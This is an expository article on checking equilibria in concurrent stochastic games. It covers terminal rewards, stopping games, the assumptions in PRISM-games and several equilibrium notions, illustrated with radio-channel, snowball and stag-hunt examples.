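# Checking equilibria in concurrent stochastic games with terminal states, rewards and stopping actions

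## Games on graphs in which players move at the same time

A concurrent stochastic game models several agents that act at the same time in a shared environment, represented as a finite graph of states. In each state, every player picks an action without knowing what the others will pick, and these actions, together with chance, determine the next state. Such games describe robots crossing the same floor, users competing for one radio channel, or an attacker and a defender in a computer network. Designers of such systems will want to know whether the players have plans that none of them would gain by abandoning, and whether those plans give a high enough chance of success or a low enough expected cost. A computer can answer that question for many games but not all, and whether it can depends largely on how the game ends.

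Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), in a form in which play halts with probability 1. Gillette and Everett extended it to games of unlimited length in 1957, according to Asadi and Chatterjee's *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026). Computer scientists later took up the model to verify systems. In *Concurrent Reachability Games* (2007, first version 1998), de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman asked when one player can bring about a target state whatever the other does. PRISM-games, an extension of the verification tool PRISM, at first handled only games in which players take turns. Release 3.0, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues presented in *PRISM-games 3.0* (2020), added simultaneous moves and equilibria. Asadi and Chatterjee's paper also gives new bounds on how hard concurrent stochastic games are to solve. In *Robust Verification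 of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), He and Parker extended PRISM-games to cases where the modeller knows each transition probability only to within an interval.

### The model

*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition that the rest of the subject uses. A game has a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n, and a finite set of states, at least one of them initial. Each player has a finite set of actions, and a function Δ gives the actions available to the players in each state. A player with no available action takes the idle action, written ⊥, so that every player always takes some action. The transition function δ takes a state and a joint action (one action for each player) and returns a probability distribution over next states. Labels such as "goal" or "crash" mark the states that matter to the analysis.

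Rewards are numbers attached to the graph. A player collects a state reward whenever play is in a given state, and an action reward whenever the players take a given joint action there. Because action rewards depend on the joint action, one player's choice can change another player's reward. A reward often measures something the player wants to keep small, such as energy used or time elapsed.

A small example from the same paper will serve for the rest of the definitions. Two users share a radio channel. Each has one message and enough energy to transmit once, and in each round each user either transmits or waits. A user who transmits alone succeeds. If both transmit at once they interfere, and the messages get through only with probability q. From the start, a round can go as follows:

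| | User 2 waits | User 2 transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 waits** | nothing changes | user 2's message gets through |
| **User 1 transmits** | user 1's message gets through | both get through with probability q, otherwise both are lost |

Play can reach five states: the start, two in which one message has been delivered and the other is still waiting, one in which both have been delivered, and one in which both users have used their energy without delivering a message. Nothing further can happen in the last two.

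Turn-based games and Markov decision processes are special cases of concurrent games. In a turn-based game, exactly one player has a real choice in each state. If it is the same player in every state, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting under uncertainty. Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, illustrates the three models with robots on a two-by-two grid. One robot, which sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell when it tries to move, gives a Markov decision process with four states. Two robots that start in opposite corners and alternate their moves give a turn-based game. When both move at once, the game is concurrent. Each robot has three possible directions at the start, so nine joint actions leave the initial state. If one robot heads east and the other south towards the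 same cell, and their moves succeed with probabilities q₁ and q₂, they crash there with probability q₁·q₂.

The choice between the turn-based and the concurrent model can affect the results. In a turn-based game, whoever moves later has seen the earlier move. Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled two investors playing against a stock market that can bar them from investing at certain points. In the turn-based version, the market can react to what the investors have just done, so the profit they can secure is artificially low. The market loses this advantage when all players move at the same time.

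### Strategies and the probability of a path

A path is a sequence of states and joint actions in which every step has positive probability under δ. A strategy for a player is a function that maps every finite path, which is the history so far, to a probability distribution over the player's available actions. A strategy is pure if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and otherwise mixed. It is memoryless if the distribution depends only on the current state. A finite-memory strategy also uses a bounded amount of information about the past. Deadlines are a common reason for needing memory, because the right action in a state may change as the rounds run out.

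A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each player. Once the profile is fixed, only chance remains, and every finite path has a definite probability. For each step, one multiplies the probabilities with which the players choose their actions, and multiplies the result by the probability that the chosen joint action leads to the next state. The probability of the path is the product over all its steps. For a path of m steps from s₀ to sₘ,

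P(path) = ∏ⱼ [ σ₁(hⱼ)(aⱼ¹) · … · σₙ(hⱼ)(aⱼⁿ) · δ(sⱼ, aⱼ)(sⱼ₊₁) ], for j = 0, …, m−1,

where hⱼ is the path up to state sⱼ, aⱼ is the joint action taken there, aⱼⁱ is player i's part in it, and σᵢ is player i's strategy.

In the radio game, suppose that q is 0.8 and that each user tosses a fair coin in every round until its message has gone, transmitting on heads. The path on which both users wait in the first round and both transmit successfully in the second has probability 0.05, because its first step has probability ½ · ½ · 1 = ¼ and its second has probability ½ · ½ · 0.8 = 0.2. To define probabilities for infinite paths, we assign the probability of each finite path to the set of all infinite paths that begin with it. A standard theorem extends this assignment, in exactly one way, to every event of interest, such as "user 1's message eventually gets through".

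### Reaching a target and accumulating reward

An objective assigns a number to each infinite path, and a player's payoff under a profile is the expected value of that number. Nearly everything that follows uses one of two kinds of objective, each of which has a version with a step bound and one without.

A reachability objective has a set T of target states. It assigns a path the number 1 if the path visits T and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is the probability of reaching T. In the bounded version, the visit must come within k steps. Let T be the states in which user 1's message has got through, let both users toss coins as before, and let p be the probability of reaching T from the start. With probability ¼ both wait and the situation repeats; with probability ¼ user 1 transmits alone and succeeds; with probability ¼ user 2 transmits alone, after which user 1 has the channel to itself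 and is certain to succeed eventually; and with probability ¼ they collide and user 1 succeeds with probability 0.8. Hence p = ¼p + ¼ + ¼ + 0.2, so p = 14/15, or about 0.93. The probability of reaching T within two steps is only 11/16.

A reward objective with a bound k measures the total reward over the first k steps, regardless of any target. For example, if user 1 uses one unit of energy to transmit, its expected energy use over two rounds of coin-tossing is ½ + ¼ = ¾. A reward objective without a bound measures the reward accumulated until the path first reaches the target T, excluding the reward of the target state itself. If the path never reaches T, the reward is infinite.

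Under that last convention, any chance of never reaching the target makes the expected reward infinite. If every round has a cost of 1, the reward until T is the time user 1 takes to get its message through. The coin-tossing profile gives an infinite expected time, because with probability 1/15 a collision destroys the message and the target is never reached. If user 1 instead waits until user 2 has sent and then transmits, the expected time is three rounds, because user 2's coin takes two rounds on average to come up heads and user 1 needs one more. An infinite value is a sensible penalty for a player who wants to minimize a cost. For a player who wants to maximize a reward, however, never reaching the target would be the best outcome, which is part of why it matters whether play has to end.

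### One-shot games and the minimax theorem

The simplest concurrent game, called a normal form game, has one state and lasts one round. Players choose actions simultaneously, possibly at random, and receive payoffs that depend on the joint action. If there are two players and their payoffs always sum to zero, the game is called a matrix game because a single matrix describes it. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the entry is what player 1 wins and player 2 loses.

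Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, shows why a player may need to randomise. Any fixed choice guarantees only −1, since the opponent may play the action that beats it. Suppose player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, and this mixture guarantees an expected payoff of v. The mixture earns x₂ − x₃ against rock, x₃ − x₁ against paper and x₁ − x₂ against scissors, and each of these must be at least v. They add up to 0, so v is at most 0. It equals 0 only if x₂ ≥ x₃ ≥ x₁ ≥ x₂, which makes all three probabilities 1/3. By symmetry, player 2 can also guarantee 0 with this mixture. An uneven mixture can still do well against a careless opponent. Santos gives an example in which player 1 plays rock two-thirds of the time, player 2 plays scissors two-thirds of the time, and each splits the remaining probability equally between the other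 two actions. Player 1 then earns ¼ on average, but if player 2 switches to paper, player 1's expected payoff drops to −½.

By the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, every matrix game has a value v. Player 1 has a mixed strategy with an expected payoff of at least v against anything player 2 does, and player 2 has a mixed strategy that holds player 1's expected payoff to at most v. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

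Players can still need to randomise when a game is played on a graph, though its value may change. In a game that de Alfaro and colleagues describe, player 1 throws a snowball at the left or the right window while player 2 stands behind one of them, and they repeat this until a throw hits. If player 1 plays deterministically, the past throws, which player 2 can see, determine the next one, so player 2 has a strategy that dodges every throw. If player 1 instead tosses a coin to choose the window, each throw hits with probability ½ whatever player 2 does. The probability of missing k times in a row is then (½)ᵏ, so player 1 eventually hits with probability 1. With only one throw, the highest probability of hitting that player 1 can guarantee is ½. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider repeated rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 wants to win a round before player 2 does. The value of this game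 is ½, and player 1 achieves it by playing each action with probability 1/3 in every round.

When two players have opposed reachability or reward objectives of the kinds above, the game again has a single value. The highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee, up to any small error, equals the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1.

### Separate payoffs and Nash equilibrium

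Most pairs of agents are not pure opponents. Two radio users would both like their messages to arrive, and neither gains from the other's failure. A one-shot game between two players with separate payoffs needs two matrices, one for each player, and so bears the name bimatrix game. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
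|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

A single value makes little sense here, and the usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Defecting gives a player −3 rather than −4 against a defector, and 0 rather than −1 against a cooperator. Both players would prefer the outcome (−1, −1), where both cooperate, but each could then gain by defecting. John Nash proved in 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

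It may have several. In a stag hunt that Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyse, a lone hunter faces a pair of hunters who act as one player. The lone hunter decides whether to cooperate, and the pair decides how many of its two members will:

| | None of the pair | One of the pair | Both of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone hunter stays out** | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Lone hunter cooperates** | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

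Everyone staying out is an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 4), because a side that cooperates alone gets nothing. Everyone cooperating is also an equilibrium, with payoffs (6, 9). There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the lone hunter cooperates with probability 4/9, and the pair cooperates fully with probability 1/3 and otherwise not at all. Each side is then indifferent between the actions it mixes, since cooperating gives the lone hunter 1/3 × 6 = 2 and the pair 4/9 × 9 = 4, the same as staying out, so the payoffs are again (2, 4). Since a game can have several equilibria, a claim about "the" equilibrium needs to specify which one is meant. The usual choice in this field is an equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

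The same definition applies to games on graphs, with whole strategies in place of single actions. The coin-tossing profile in the radio game is not an equilibrium if each user wants to maximise the probability that its own message arrives, because user 1 can raise this probability from 14/15 to 1 by waiting until user 2 has sent.

### What a probabilistic model checker does

A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes a probabilistic model and a property written in a formal language, and computes either a number or a yes-or-no answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) recounts that the field began in the 1980s with algorithms for checking randomised programs. The first models were Markov chains, in which nobody makes any choices, and Markov decision processes; games were added later. For a radio channel much like the one above, PRISM-games can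 compute the highest probability with which user 1 can make sure of being the first to transmit successfully, whatever user 2 does. It can also check whether there is an equilibrium in which both messages are certain to get through. The tool can return the strategies as well, a task called strategy synthesis, which *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) counts as one of the technique's two main uses.

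A simulator instead draws random runs and averages them, and with enough runs the average comes close to the true probability. Statistical model checking does this systematically and attaches statistical guarantees to the estimate. It works best on models without choices and over a limited number of steps. To simulate a game, someone must first supply the strategies. A simulation of the coin-tossing users would settle near 0.93 without showing that user 1 has a better strategy. Establishing an equilibrium requires ruling out every alternative strategy of every player, including those nobody thought of trying. A model checker can do this because it constructs the whole state graph and computes over all the actions in every state. This takes considerable memory and time, and for objectives without a step bound the results are usually approximations too, though for a different reason.

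A probabilistic model checker also checks only one particular finite model at a time, with the probabilities that the modeller entered. In 2005 McIver and Morgan used probabilistic model checking to test a conjecture about which starting positions make a certain randomised network algorithm slowest. The checks supported the conjecture, but a general proof came more than ten years later.

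## Terminal states and games that must end

In the radio game both users can wait forever, so the modeller has to decide what an endless wait is worth to each of them. Many algorithms and proofs avoid this question by assuming that play ends, or at least that everything the players care about is eventually settled. This assumption has several versions, and the stronger ones make the mathematics easier but admit fewer models.

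### Terminal states and terminal rewards

A terminal state is a state in which play ends and payoffs are fixed. In *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) define it as a state where the players have no actions. In *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025), a state is terminal if every action leads back to it with probability 1 and its reward is 0, so play formally continues but no player's total changes. The two definitions describe the same games. The second is convenient for programs because every path is infinite, so none needs special treatment.

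A terminal reward is the number a player receives when play reaches a particular terminal state. In a game with terminal rewards, a player's payoff depends only on which terminal state play reaches, not on the route to it. The radio game has two terminal states. Each user could receive 1 in the state where both messages got through and 0 in the state where a collision destroyed both. The states where one message has been sent and the other is waiting are not terminal, because the second user can still transmit.

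Terminal rewards are close to the reachability objective from the previous section, but the two can give different payoffs. Suppose user 1 has delivered its message and user 2 then waits forever. User 1 has reached its target, so its reachability payoff is 1, but its payoff with terminal rewards is 0 because play never reaches a terminal state.

### What endless play is worth

There are three common conventions:

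| Objective | Payoff of a path that goes on for ever without reaching the states in question |
|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0 for every player |
| Probability of reaching a target | 0 |
| Reward until a target | infinite |

Assigning 0 to plays that never end can affect how a terminal-reward game should be played. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2016) describes a game in which player 1 has one snowball and player 2 wants to run across the road. In each round player 1 waits or throws, and player 2 hides or runs. Player 1 gets 1 for hitting a running opponent, and −1 for throwing at a hidden one or for waiting while the opponent runs across. If player 1 always waits and player 2 always hides, both get 0, so endless waiting is better for player 1 than a miss and worse than a hit. If we add 2 to each of player 1's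 terminal rewards, a hit is worth 3 and a miss 1, but endless waiting is still worth 0. Player 1 would now rather throw at a hidden opponent than wait forever. In a game that is certain to end, adding 2 would raise player 1's payoff by 2 under every profile and leave the equilibria unchanged.

The infinite reward can make never finishing the best strategy for a player who wants to maximise its reward. Take a game with one player and two states, s and the target t. In s the player can finish, which earns 5 and leads to t, or go on, which earns nothing and stays in s. A player who goes on a thousand times and then finishes earns 5. So does a player who finishes with probability 1/100 on every move, since it finishes eventually with probability 1. But a player who always goes on never reaches t, so its payoff is infinite by convention, although it has collected nothing.

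The same would be true if each move that continued the game gave a reward of −1. Finishing with probability 1/100 on each move would then mean continuing for 99 moves on average, with an expected payoff of 5 − 99 = −94, while never finishing would still count as infinitely good.

If a path that never reaches the target counted only the energy spent along it, a robot trying to save energy could do best by standing still. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that an earlier version of their logic had several treatments of paths that miss the target. They kept only the one that gives these paths an infinite value, which is the default in PRISM. They write that adding the other treatments would be straightforward when two sides have opposed goals, but that no algorithm existed in 2020 for using them with equilibria. Infinite payoffs cause no problem for the computation when the sides are opposed,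 because PRISM-games first searches the graph for the states from which the maximising side can keep the probability of reaching the target below 1, and sets their value to infinity.

### A chance of ending at every move

The oldest way to exclude endless play is also the most restrictive. Shapley assumed that in every state, whatever the players do, there is a positive probability that the game ends at that move. Let s be the smallest of these probabilities and M the largest amount that can change hands in a single move. The probability that play is still going after t moves is at most (1 − s)ᵗ, so the expected total that one player wins from the other is at most

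M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s,

as Kalogiannis (2021) shows in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes. By the same calculation, all the payoffs after the first t moves add up to at most (1 − s)ᵗ · M/s in expectation. If s is 0.1 and M is 1, the whole game is worth at most 10, and everything after move 50 is worth at most about 0.05. Shapley's condition thus lets one replace an unlimited game by a finite one with a known error.

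A chance of ending affects expected payoffs in the same way as discounting, which gives later payoffs less weight. Let α(u) be the probability that the game ends when play is in state u. The players receive the payoff of the tenth move only if the game survives the first nine, so its weight in the expected total is the product of the nine survival probabilities 1 − α(u) for the states play has passed through. The weights are the same in a game that never ends but in which each visit to u multiplies all later payoffs by 1 − α(u).

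Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, calls discounted games special cases of Shapley's, because a discounted game normally has a single discount factor, whereas the chance of ending may vary from state to state in Shapley's games. According to Gimbert and Zielonka (2004), in *Discounting infinite games but how and why?*, later work on discounted games dropped varying factors as an unnecessary complication. Asadi and Chatterjee call the two kinds of game equivalent. This is also correct, because any game of Shapley's kind can be converted into one with the single discount factor 1 − s. The conversion divides every probability of moving on to another state by 1 − s, which the discount then cancels, and sends the remaining probability to a terminal state with reward 0.

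Few real systems have a chance of ending at every move. In the radio game, nothing happens when both users wait. A modeller can add a chance of ending artificially, but this changes the problem being solved. Suppose that the channel closes for good with probability 1/10 after every round, and that both users toss coins as before. User 1's message now gets through with probability about 0.84, compared with 0.93 when the channel stays open. If the channel closes with probability 1/100, the message gets through with probability about 0.92. A small chance of closing gives a good approximation here, but not always. For long-run average rewards, which include reachability as a special case, Asadi and Chatterjee cite a guarantee that the discounted value is close to the undiscounted one when the discount factor is doubly exponentially close to 1. This means that it differs from 1 by roughly 1/2^(2ⁿ),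 where n grows with the size of the game. For n = 6, the difference is already about 1 in 18 billion billion.

### Ending with probability 1

A less restrictive condition requires only that play reach a terminal state with probability 1 under every strategy profile, so some moves may have no chance of ending the game. Games that meet this condition are called stopping games. Henzinger and Thejaswini use "stopping" in this sense, and *Polytopal Stochastic Games* calls the same condition "almost surely stopping". Vrieze reserves "stopping" for Shapley's games, which are a special case. Here the word has the wider meaning throughout.

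A small example shows how the two conditions differ. Play moves from state A to B, then to C, then to a terminal state. Each move succeeds with probability ½, and otherwise play returns to A. No single move from A or B can end the game, so this is not one of Shapley's games. But play ends once three moves in a row succeed, which happens with probability 1.

The condition is demanding because it must hold under every strategy profile, including those that no sensible player would choose. In the game of the snowball and the two windows from the previous section, player 1 can force a hit with probability 1 by tossing a coin for each throw. The game is still not a stopping game, because no throw ever hits if player 1 always throws at the left window and player 2 always stands behind the right one. The radio game is not a stopping game either, because both users might wait for ever, though this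 serves neither of them.

In exchange, the modeller doesn't have to decide what endless play is worth. Endless paths have probability 0 in a stopping game, so their payoffs don't affect any expected payoff. Henzinger and Thejaswini consider the restriction sound for processes that should end at some point but have no fixed limit on their length. Even in stopping games, it is undecidable in general whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs in given ranges. Bouyer and colleagues observe that researchers who need play to end either derive this from discounting or impose it as a condition on the game. A modeller who imposes the condition has to check that the game satisfies it.

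### How a program checks that a game must end

The definition refers to infinitely many strategy profiles, but a program can check it on the graph alone. The program merges all the players into one, who picks the joint action in every state, and checks whether this single player could keep the game going for ever. Merging the players does not change the result, even though the merged player can coordinate its choices in ways that separate players cannot. If it can stay in a set of states for ever, it can do so by always choosing the same joint action in each state, and separate players can do the same by each playing their own part of that action.

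To look for such a set, the program starts with all the non-terminal states that play can reach. It removes every state in which each joint action has some chance of leading out of the set. This may leave other states without a joint action that is certain to keep play in the set, so the program repeats the step until there is nothing more to remove. If no states are left, the game is a stopping game. If some are left, each has a joint action that is certain to keep play among them, so the players can go on for ever.

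In the game with states A, B and C, the program removes C first, because any move from C may end the game. It then removes B, since a move from B may lead to C, and finally A. In the radio game it removes nothing, because the users can wait in each of the three non-terminal states.

With N non-terminal states, the program needs at most N rounds of removal. It checks only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are, so an error in the modeller's probability estimates cannot change the answer unless it makes a possible transition impossible or an impossible one possible.

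### How long a stopping game can last

The order in which the program removes states also gives a lower bound on the probability that play ends within N moves. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the game. In a state removed in the first round, every joint action leads to a terminal state with probability at least p. In a state removed in the second round, every joint action leads to a terminal state or a state from the first round with probability at least p, and so on. From a state removed in round i, play therefore ends within i moves with probability at least pⁱ, whatever the players do. Since i is at most N, play from any state ends within N moves with probability at least pᴺ.

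The chance that play survives N moves is then at most 1 − pᴺ. Because this holds from every state, the next N moves reduce the chance by the same factor again, and the probability that the game is still going after kN moves is at most

(1 − pᴺ)ᵏ.

Henzinger and Thejaswini prove this bound, also by merging the players into one. They consider the merged player's best strategy for avoiding the terminal states. Since the game ends even under that strategy, some path of at most N moves leads to a terminal state, and each move on it has probability at least p.

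In the example with A, B and C, N is 3 and p is ½, so pᴺ is 1/8. After 30 moves (k = 10), the bound is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.26. The true probability that the game is still going is about 0.09, which is the chance of never having three successes in a row in 30 moves. The bound is exact for the first three moves from A, because the chance that the game continues after them is 7/8.

For larger games the bound can be very weak. With 20 states and p = ½, pᴺ is about one in a million, and the bound falls below 1 per cent only after nearly 100 million moves. Henzinger and Thejaswini accept this weakness in their algorithm for finding approximate equilibria, which has to consider a number of moves that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

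The bound is still useful because it is the same for every profile. Suppose all terminal rewards lie between −R and R. If two profiles agree for the first kN moves, only games that last longer can end differently, so each player's expected payoffs under the two profiles differ by at most 2R(1 − pᴺ)ᵏ. With three states, p = ½ and R = 1, changing what the players do after move 120 changes each player's expected payoff by at most 0.01.

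### The conditions in PRISM-games

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use conditions that depend on what the players want. Play itself need not end, but the outcome of each player's objective must settle. Their first condition (Assumption 1) concerns two sides with opposed goals, and the other two concern equilibria:

| | Property to check | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption 1** | The reward that one side can guarantee until a target, when some rewards are negative | From any state with a negative reward, play reaches the target, or a state that it can never leave and where all rewards are 0 |
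| **Assumption 2** | An equilibrium in which a player wants b to happen, with a true at every step before that ("a until b") | From every state, play reaches a state where b is true or a is false |
| **Assumption 3** | An equilibrium in which a player's payoff is the reward until a target | From every state, play reaches the target |

In each case the condition must hold with probability 1 under every strategy profile. No condition is needed for properties with a step bound or for the probability that one side can guarantee against the other.

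Assumption 2 is based on how an objective of the form "a until b" is settled. The player wins when b becomes true and loses if a becomes false first. For example, a robot may want to reach its goal without crashing, so a is "no crash so far" and b is "at the goal". Once the robot has crashed or arrived, the rest of the path doesn't affect this objective.

A plain "eventually b" is the special case in which a is always true. Because a never becomes false, the player can never officially lose, and Assumption 2 then requires b to happen, and so the player to succeed, with probability 1 under every strategy profile. Taken literally, the assumption excludes every plain reachability objective worth checking.

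The remedy is to label the states in which the goal has become impossible. In the radio game where the channel closes with probability 1/10 after each round, user 1 wants its message to get through eventually. This objective fails Assumption 2, since the channel may close too early or a collision may destroy the message. We can label as "lost" every state from which user 1's message can no longer get through, and restate the objective as "not lost until delivered". Since the channel closes sooner or later, play reaches a lost or delivered state with probability 1, and the assumption holds. The same paths satisfy both objectives, because a path on which the message gets through cannot have visited a lost state earlier. The program can find the lost states itself by searching backwards from the states where the message has been delivered and labelling every state the search doesn't reach.

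The label does not help in the original radio game, where both users can wait forever without losing or delivering anything. The modeller has to either change the model, for example by letting the channel close, or bound the number of steps.

Assumption 3 has no equally harmless remedy. Suppose user 1 wants to minimise the time until its message gets through. If there is any chance of losing the message, the expected time is infinite. Widening the target to "delivered or lost" would satisfy the assumption in the game with the closing channel, but a user who only wants to reach this target quickly is as happy to lose the message as to deliver it. To prevent this, the modeller has to add a penalty for losing the message, and the result may depend on the size of the penalty.

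Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that standard graph algorithms can check all three assumptions, and they report that the assumptions did not limit them in their case studies. But they built the models in those studies themselves, and someone starting from an existing system may have to add deadlines or labels first.

### Why negative rewards need a condition

Without these conditions, the values that PRISM-games computes may never converge. Value iteration starts every state at 0 and repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its successors. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a small example with a negative reward in which one state's value oscillates forever between 0 and −1, and another's between 0 and 1.

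A loop of two states is enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose that leaving s₁ earns −1 and leads to s₂, while leaving s₂ earns 1 and leads back to s₁. After one round of value iteration, the values are −1 for s₁ and 1 for s₂. After the second round, both values are 0, since −1 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0. After the third, they are −1 and 1 again. The values keep alternating because the total reward along the loop does not converge. They also never match the official payoff, which is infinite because play never reaches a target.

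Assumption 1 excludes such loops. Suppose instead that each move from s₁ or s₂ earns the same reward, then leads to the target with probability 1/10 and otherwise continues round the loop. The values v₁ and v₂ then satisfy v₁ = −1 + 0.9v₂ and v₂ = 1 + 0.9v₁, and the only solution is v₁ ≈ −0.53 and v₂ ≈ 0.53. Value iteration still oscillates around these values, but each swing is a tenth smaller than the last.

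When players have separate goals, value iteration can oscillate in this way even if no reward is negative, so Assumptions 2 and 3 apply whatever the signs of the rewards.

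## Which equilibrium is meant

Even in a game that is certain to end, some equilibria rely on plans that a player would abandon when the time came. So whether a game has an equilibrium with a given payoff can depend on the kind of equilibrium.

### Nash equilibrium on a graph

Let uᵢ(σ, s) be player i's expected payoff when play starts in state s and everyone follows the profile σ. The profile is a Nash equilibrium from s if, for every player i and every other strategy τ of that player,

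uᵢ(σ, s) ≥ uᵢ(σ with τ in place of σᵢ, s).

The alternative τ may be randomised and may depend on the whole history. But if the other players' strategies are memoryless, player i faces a Markov decision process, and for the objectives considered here a checker only has to compare σᵢ with the best strategy in that process.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two equilibria in the radio game for users who each want their own message to get through. In one, user 1 waits until user 2 has transmitted, and in the other the roles are swapped. In either case, both messages get through with probability 1.

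A small change in the objective removes these equilibria. Suppose each user wants to be among the first to get a message through, so that a user who succeeds second gains nothing. The payoffs in the first round are:

| | User 2 waits | User 2 transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 waits** | the round repeats | 0, 1 |
| **User 1 transmits** | 1, 0 | q, q |

Now the only equilibrium is for both users to transmit immediately. If the other user transmits, a user gets q by transmitting and 0 by waiting. If the other user waits, transmitting gives 1, the highest possible payoff. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because they can both win only if a collision succeeds, and it may fail. At least one of them therefore expects less than 1 and would do better to transmit now. With q = 0.8, each user's probability of success falls from 1 to 0.8. With q = 0.3, the payoffs add up to 0.6, although letting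 one user go first would give a total of 1.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) describes two people who can sign a document, one after the other. Both earn money if both sign, and otherwise neither earns anything. If both plan never to sign, the profile is a Nash equilibrium, because the first person gains nothing by signing alone. But the equilibrium depends on the second person refusing even after the first has signed, when signing would earn money.

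Brice also imagines cars that share a narrow car-park entrance under a priority rule. If one car jumps the queue, all the others stop for ever. The rule is a Nash equilibrium because no car gains by jumping the queue, but drivers who want to get home would not stay stopped just to punish someone.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. Let uᵢ(σ, h) be player i's expected payoff when the history h has already happened and everyone follows σ from then on. The profile σ is subgame-perfect if, after every history h, no player i can raise uᵢ(σ, h) by changing only their own strategy. This includes histories that σ would never produce, such as one in which a player signs although σ has them refuse. In the signing game, only the profile in which both players sign is subgame-perfect.

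Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the notion slightly differently, as a Nash equilibrium from every state. The two definitions agree for memoryless strategies, but theirs is weaker for strategies with memory. In the signing game, the second person could plan to sign if play starts at their turn but refuse if play reaches it from the first person's turn. If the first person refuses, this is a Nash equilibrium from every state, even though the second person's threat to refuse is empty.

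### Equilibria up to a small gain

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. A subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium meets the same condition after every history.

Suppose that in the radio game q = 0.8 and each user wants its own message to arrive. User 1 transmits at once. User 2 waits for user 1 to finish, except that with probability 1/100 it transmits in the first round by mistake. Overall, each message gets through with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because user 2 would do better never to make the mistake. But no user can get more than 1, so neither can gain more than 0.002 by deviating, and the profile is a 0.002-equilibrium.

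The payoffs of an ε-equilibrium may be far from those of any exact one. For example, two players in a one-shot game each start with 1, and each may defect, which earns the defector an extra 0.01 and costs the other player 1. Defecting is always better, so in the only Nash equilibrium both players defect and get 0.01 each. If neither defects, each gets 1 and could gain only 0.01 by defecting, so this is a 0.01-equilibrium. Its total payoff of 2 is the highest of any 0.01-equilibrium and a hundred times that of the exact equilibrium.

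### The highest total and the lowest cost

A welfare-optimal equilibrium has the highest sum of payoffs among all equilibria, though a profile that is not an equilibrium may have a higher sum. In the stag hunt from the first section, the three equilibria have payoffs (2, 4), (2, 4) and (6, 9), so only the one in which everyone cooperates is welfare-optimal.

When payoffs are costs, the aim is a cost-optimal equilibrium, the one with the lowest sum of costs. It can be found by negating all payoffs and looking for the equilibrium with the highest sum. Minimising a cost c is the same as maximising −c, so the best replies, and therefore the equilibria, are the same in both games. Negating the payoffs also negates their expected values, so this works for games on graphs too.

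The players' aims change with the sign, though, so the same numbers read as costs usually have different equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues work this out for the stag hunt table:

| Equilibrium when the entries are costs | Costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter cooperates, none of the pair does | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Lone hunter picks either action with probability ½; none or one of the pair cooperates, with probability ½ each | 2, 4 | 6 |
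| Lone hunter stays out, both of the pair cooperate | 2, 0 | 2 |

The last is cost-optimal. When the entries were rewards, the best equilibrium was for everyone to cooperate. Now that they are costs, that outcome has the highest cost in the table and is no longer an equilibrium.

The best sum is unique, but several pairs of payoffs may have that sum. Suppose each radio user has a cost of 1 for each of the first ten rounds that begin with its message undelivered, and q is again 0.8. If user 1 transmits first and user 2 second, the costs are 1 and 2. This is an equilibrium, because user 2's expected cost would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 if it also transmitted in the first round. If user 2 goes first, the costs are 2 and 1. Both equilibria have the lowest possible sum, 3, so the sum can't be used to choose between them.

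PRISM-games breaks such ties by choosing the welfare-optimal equilibrium with the highest payoff for player 1. When payoffs are negated costs, this rule lets the first-listed radio user transmit first. If player 1's payoffs are also tied, the rule then maximises player 2's payoff, but this has no effect in two-player games because equal sums make player 2's payoffs equal too. The individual payoffs in the tool's output may therefore depend on the order in which the model lists the players.

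On a graph, "the highest sum" can mean the highest in each state, given the choices already made for later rounds, or the highest among all subgame-perfect equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the first meaning, which gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium but not always the one with the highest sum. For example, suppose the lone hunter and the pair play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, then the stag hunt, and add up the payoffs. The state-by-state choice gives (6, 9) in the second round whatever happened in the first, so nothing deters defection. Both sides defect in the first round for −3 each, and the totals are (3, 6), with sum 9.

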